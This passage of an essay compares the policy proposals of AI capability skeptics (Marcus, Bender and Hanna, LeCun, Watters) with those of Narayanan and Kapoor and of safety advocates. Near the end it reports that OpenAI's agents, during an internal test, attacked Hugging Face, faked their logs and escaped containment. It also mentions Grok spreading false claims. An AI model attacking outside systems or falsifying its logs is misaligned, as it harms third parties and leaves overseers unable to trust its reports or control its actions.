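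Surveillance inside the companies raises fewer concerns, because an embedded evaluator watches a developer that has chosen to build something potentially dangerous, and the public gives up no privacy. Evaluators are useful even to governments that later want a treaty, since those governments would already know what compliance looks like at domestic companies. Checking China's laboratories would be much harder. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a new US–China hotline for reporting incidents, but each side chooses what to disclose through it.

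### Preparing to change course

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to stay ready to change course if the evidence changes. Amodei's waiting period has some of this flexibility, because an agency could lengthen it without a new law. A legislature could go further and specify in advance what would justify a longer wait. For instance, the wait might start at 14 days and rise to 90 if evaluators found that a company's pace had doubled again and that AI was the main cause. A skeptic who thinks the pace will level off would expect the longer wait never to apply.

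Measurement takes time. Cotra writes that her colleagues at METR spent months on the investigation they published in November, and the acceleration they found had begun about a year earlier. If progress is compounding, a rule triggered by such a report could take effect one or two model generations too late. Evaluators already inside a company, with new data every week, could shorten the delay considerably. Skeptics who want to rely on changing course later therefore have a strong reason to want those evaluators in place now.

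## What other capability skeptics recommend

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also wants AI companies to pause, although he does not expect their models to become superintelligent. He has criticized language models for years and doubts that they lead to general intelligence. Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Yann LeCun share his low opinion of these models, but Bender and Hanna urge people to refuse the technology, while LeCun wants everyone to have it.

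### A pause until AI is reliable

In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) fears that companies are giving machines power over the world before anyone can trust them. He worries because the machines are too unreliable, not because they are too smart. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he writes. He thinks extinction is unlikely because people live in so many places, differ genetically and would fight back. But he takes seriously catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that AI disinformation starts or escalates, and cyberattacks that destroy infrastructure.

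Weak AI could still be dangerous if many copies of it are in use. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions, and a million copies of it each take 100 actions a day. They would make 10,000 serious mistakes a day. The damage would depend on what the copies can access, such as bank accounts or power stations. On this reasoning, doubts about AI's abilities strengthen the case for restricting it.

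Marcus contrasts language models with older, deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input. He notes that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. He wants developers either to make language models reliable or to start again with determinism as the goal. But a deterministic program can be consistently wrong. Epic's sepsis tool would presumably have given the same answer every time for the same patient, and it still missed most cases.

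Unpredictability also troubles some people who largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. In his Prospect column *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman objects only to the word "normal". For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions, even about the weather, with false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Zuckerman thinks programmers can no longer assume that the computer is following their instructions and that any mistake is their own.

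#### What Marcus has asked governments to do

Marcus set out most of his program in May 2023, when he testified to the US Senate alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. He asked for a federal agency that could review AI systems before release, monitor them in use and recall faulty ones, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). He compared the review to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. In remarks published by TIME, he also said that independent scientists should have access to the systems before their wide release. He suggested an international body for AI safety, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. The following month, he told senators that the "fundamental challenge" was that AI moves faster than government (Marcus, *Replies to Senate Queries*, 2023).

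Narayanan and Kapoor would notice a weakness in the comparison with medicines. A drug company tests a pill on patients with a particular disease, but a reviewer cannot test a chatbot for every purpose its users might think of. Marcus's agency could partly make up for this by recalling products that turned out to be harmful, though it could not recall an open-weight model.

In August 2024 Marcus supported SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. Late amendments had removed a planned state agency and weakened the attorney general's power to sue a careless company before a disaster. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus regretted these changes but valued what was left, including the whistleblower protections. He quoted Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, who said that AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care, but that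 a law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them.

One of Marcus's readers shared his low opinion of language models and opposed the bill for that reason. The reader argued that these models provide only information that people can find elsewhere, so a law against the disasters they might enable would just give official support to the industry's hype. Marcus thought the bill was worth passing if it made even one company more careful.

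Marcus also wanted a federal law, because he thought a patchwork of state rules could stifle AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect more from AI than he does, prefer several regulators.

#### His position in 2026

By September 2026 Marcus had moved further toward the safety advocates, though he still rejected some of their proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to pause AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country because he thought it would leave the United States behind. He also thought Sanders and Casar underestimated how hard it is to measure AI against people, and that their bill neglected present harms.

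He preferred a rule from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the group that called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023. It would let developers keep making narrow tools and models well below the frontier. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing a capable independent authority "with high assurance" that they could align, control and oversee those systems.

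Aguirre's rule is stricter than Amodei's plan about when a company may train a model. Amodei's plan allows training unless the government finds the risk unacceptable, while Aguirre's rule forbids it until the company has proved its case. A skeptic is thus recommending a rule close to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

Six days later Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. He had lost faith in the government, which he considered too close to the industry, and he described a boycott as a last resort. He would end the pause once companies had made their models trustworthy, and he wants the United States to make a deal with China so that both countries slow down. A boycott would reduce the companies' income but would not directly affect the models they use internally, and an internal test led to the attack on Hugging Face.

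### Refusing both stories

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna*. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, attacks the hype around AI, and they put "AI" in quotation marks because they regard the term as part of the sales pitch. Bender also co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they string words together by probability without understanding them.

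These skeptics think people can lose their jobs to a machine that does the work badly. A manager who believes the sales pitch may fire a translator and leave customers with worse translations. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender speaks of workers who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job." She wants regulators to focus on harms to labor, the environment, education and health care, and to listen to the people who experience them. She spoke on the day Anthropic went public, and worried that the industry would use its new money to influence officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers.

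Bender and Hanna therefore see warnings of catastrophe as part of the hype. A September 2026 issue of their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, describes a subculture in the industry that believes it is building "a machine god, possibly a malevolent one". When Sanders held a panel on AI as an existential threat, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* to criticizing him. Marcus also disagreed with Sanders that year, but he thought Sanders's remedy was too broad, while Bender and Hanna rejected his account of the danger.

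#### Labor, data and the right to say no

They want more than regulation. In 2023, Bender and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause by asking for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and make clear when people are looking at synthetic media. *The AI Con* also argues for stronger rights over personal data and stronger protection for workers. In January 2026, their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, discussed OpenAI's interest in ChatGPT users' health data alongside a strike by 15,000 nurses.

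Workers can refuse to use AI through a union contract as well as individually. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won an agreement under which studios cannot require them to use AI. A union can negotiate such a clause without deciding how intelligent AI is.

Bender has become less willing to compromise. In August, Bender (2026) announced an essay on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance, which criticizes talk of "ethical" or "responsible" use of AI. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about schools. The hosts and their guest think such language makes automation look inevitable and does nothing to reduce harm to students.

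Their low view of the technology has become harder to defend as AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but much of the policy they recommend doesn't depend on that view. Translators, for example, need a union more if AI can do their work. In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that hype is harmful whether or not its claims are accurate, because it helps the industry gain money and power and spreads AI before the public has had a say. He therefore thinks teaching people what AI can do is not enough, and wants them to challenge the industry's legitimacy and organize to change its direction.

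Refusal is harder to justify when AI works and the people refusing it are not the ones who would benefit. If a program finds tumors that doctors miss, a hospital that rejects it harms its patients, who may have had no part in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of testing each use works better here than general resistance.

#### Watters's criticism of "normal"

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, made a similar argument against Narayanan and Kapoor. In her November 23 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she accepts that they meant to counter the fear of superintelligence. She thinks people who spread that fear exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she objects to calling AI normal, because the word suggests that technology moves in one direction, called progress, and that people must get used to it.

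She draws on *Forces of Production*, David Noble's history of industrial automation in postwar America. Noble argued that engineers anticipate what owners and government agencies want because they need their support to do their work. His main example was the machine tool. Engineers had a system that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them, but companies and the Air Force favored one that ran on programs written away from the shop floor, which gave managers more control. Later generations could easily mistake this outcome for the natural course of technology.

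Watters admits that her reading of the essay may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is. Narayanan and Kapoor intend "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription is that people can and should stay in control rather than surrender, and in their account, institutions have a great deal of power over the pace of diffusion.

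Watters's criticism is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's policies. They want governments to help useful AI spread, and they judge restrictions by whether people could reasonably reject them. Watters could apply the same test to promotion. If a school district spends public money on AI tutors and requires every teacher to use them, a teacher who believes that children learn better from people has a reasonable objection, much as a founder does who loses a license because officials fear superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's test protects the founder more clearly because they apply it to restrictions.

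### Open models against a few companies

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems meant to predict the physical consequences of actions. According to *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026), he thinks language models will "not lead to intelligence on a human level". AMI Labs had just raised €890 million on the premise that AI needs a different approach, so he has a commercial interest in this view as well as a scientific one.

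He gave his fullest recent account of it in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026 (transcript in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He described language models as good at storing knowledge and repeating it at the right moment. He made exceptions for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and thought AI could hardly improve itself in any other field.

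AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, which takes far more than the "little bit" of invention he allowed for, though those results still fit his point about checking. But much of AI research is programming and mathematics, so his two exceptions are also the skills that matter most for recursive self-improvement. For his skepticism to hold, agents would have to remain poor at judging which ideas to pursue, the obstacle that CRUX found.

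LeCun mainly fears that a few American and Chinese companies will control what people know. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argues that because every assistant has biases, people need many to choose from, just as they need a choice of newspapers. Few countries can afford to build a leading model, so he sees open models as the only way to provide that choice.

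His proposed solution, Project Tapestry, would let many countries and institutions train one model together. Each partner would train a copy on its own computers, using its own data, then share the resulting parameters (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) but not the data. Afterward, anyone could adapt the shared model to a particular language or purpose. Groups from India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries, among others, had joined by June.

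Laws written for companies would fit such a project badly. For instance, the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with large revenues, and a consortium of universities might have almost no revenue.

#### What he would regulate

LeCun has argued for years that regulating AI research and development would help big companies shut out competitors, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports. He made a similar argument against the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, telling an audience in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). He compared the order to banning the printing press.

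The comparison to a printed book works better for a chatbot that explains chemistry than for an agent that acts, because an agent can carry out instructions itself, quickly and on a large scale.

In November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). It had reportedly sought narrower limits on models linked to unauthorized copying. Even those limits would shield Anthropic from competition, but this doesn't show that Amodei's fears are insincere.

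LeCun accepts some safety rules. In Seoul in October, he rejected calls for a slowdown and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Aviation regulators inspect and certify every airliner design before it carries passengers, so his comparison implies something like the review Marcus wants for AI, though he may not have intended that. LeCun could answer that certification covers finished products and leaves research free, but this distinction is less clear for open-weight models, because publishing the research also releases the product.

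### What separates the skeptics

The table compares these positions with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Entries in italics are inferences from their other proposals.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Marcus | Bender and Hanna | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Yes, especially for high-stakes systems | Yes, with access for independent scientists | Yes, especially about training data | *Prefers open models to legal duties* |
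| Incident reporting | Yes | *Yes, to support monitoring and recalls* | *Yes, if it covers present harms to workers and the public* | *Not a priority* |
| Review before release | Audits, but no general license | Yes, as for medicines | *Not enough, because some uses should not exist* | *Safety standards, but no limits on research* |
| Open weights | Yes, cautiously | *Only after review, for the most powerful models* | *No answer to the harms they stress* | Yes, strongly |
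| Faster adoption | Yes, where AI is useful and safe | No, not until it is reliable | No | Yes, with many local versions |

Marcus and LeCun disagree about nearly every measure in the table, even though their views of capability are very similar. Both think the industry has bet on the wrong kind of system, and neither expects AI to wipe out humanity.

They also draw different lessons from the same events. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the agents had done what they were asked in badly designed test environments (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Marcus thinks such escapes show that language models are too erratic to have access to the internet. LeCun is right that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to contain its agents. But nobody had asked the agents to attack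 Hugging Face or fake their logs, so better containment would not fully address Marcus's concern.

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) objects to the whole vocabulary of "rogue" agents. Sinha regards language models as text predictors with no concept of truth, and thinks that describing them as minds distorts the law. Sinha wants to make regulation more effective, even though this view of AI sounds closer to LeCun's than to Marcus's. This is another example of how little a low view of AI indicates about a person's position on regulation.

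These skeptics all distrust the AI companies, but their policies differ depending on who they think can restrain the companies. LeCun relies on competitors with open models. Marcus first relied on a government agency, but has turned to customers because he thinks the government failed. Bender, Hanna and Green look to organized workers and communities, and Narayanan and Kapoor want competition along with several regulators.

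Much of the remaining disagreement among these skeptics comes from their attitudes to AI adoption. LeCun and the two Princeton researchers expect society to gain from wide use of AI, so they defend open models as a way to share the gains. Bender and Hanna would rather people did not use AI, so they have little reason to care who owns it. Marcus wants a temporary pause because he still hopes that AI can do good.

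These skeptics are few and outspoken, so the pattern may not hold for skeptics in general. Their recommendations also depend to different degrees on their views of AI's capabilities. If LeCun came to believe that AI could soon outwit the people running it, he would struggle to keep defending unrestricted access, whereas Bender and Hanna could change their minds about AI's abilities and keep most of their demands.

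Marcus's recommendations are closer to the AI Futures Project's than to LeCun's. Both he and Lifland support a temporary pause and a deal with China, although Lifland fears machines that are too capable and Marcus fears machines that make too many mistakes. They would probably disagree about when to end the pause, because Marcus might consider a model reliable enough while Lifland still doubted that anyone could align its successors.

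Bender and Hanna overlap with safety advocates in a less obvious way. After the November 2026 elections, their podcast welcomed the widespread rejection of data centers by voters. Each canceled data center makes computing power slightly scarcer, and Lifland wants to cap computing power for AI research. But a company can often build in another town, and Bender and Hanna do not want an alliance with safety advocates. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) criticizes leading Democrats for growing closer to "AI safety" advocates, whom it calls "grifters". A legislator who wanted both groups' votes would do better with a bill about electricity, water and jobs than with one about superintelligence.
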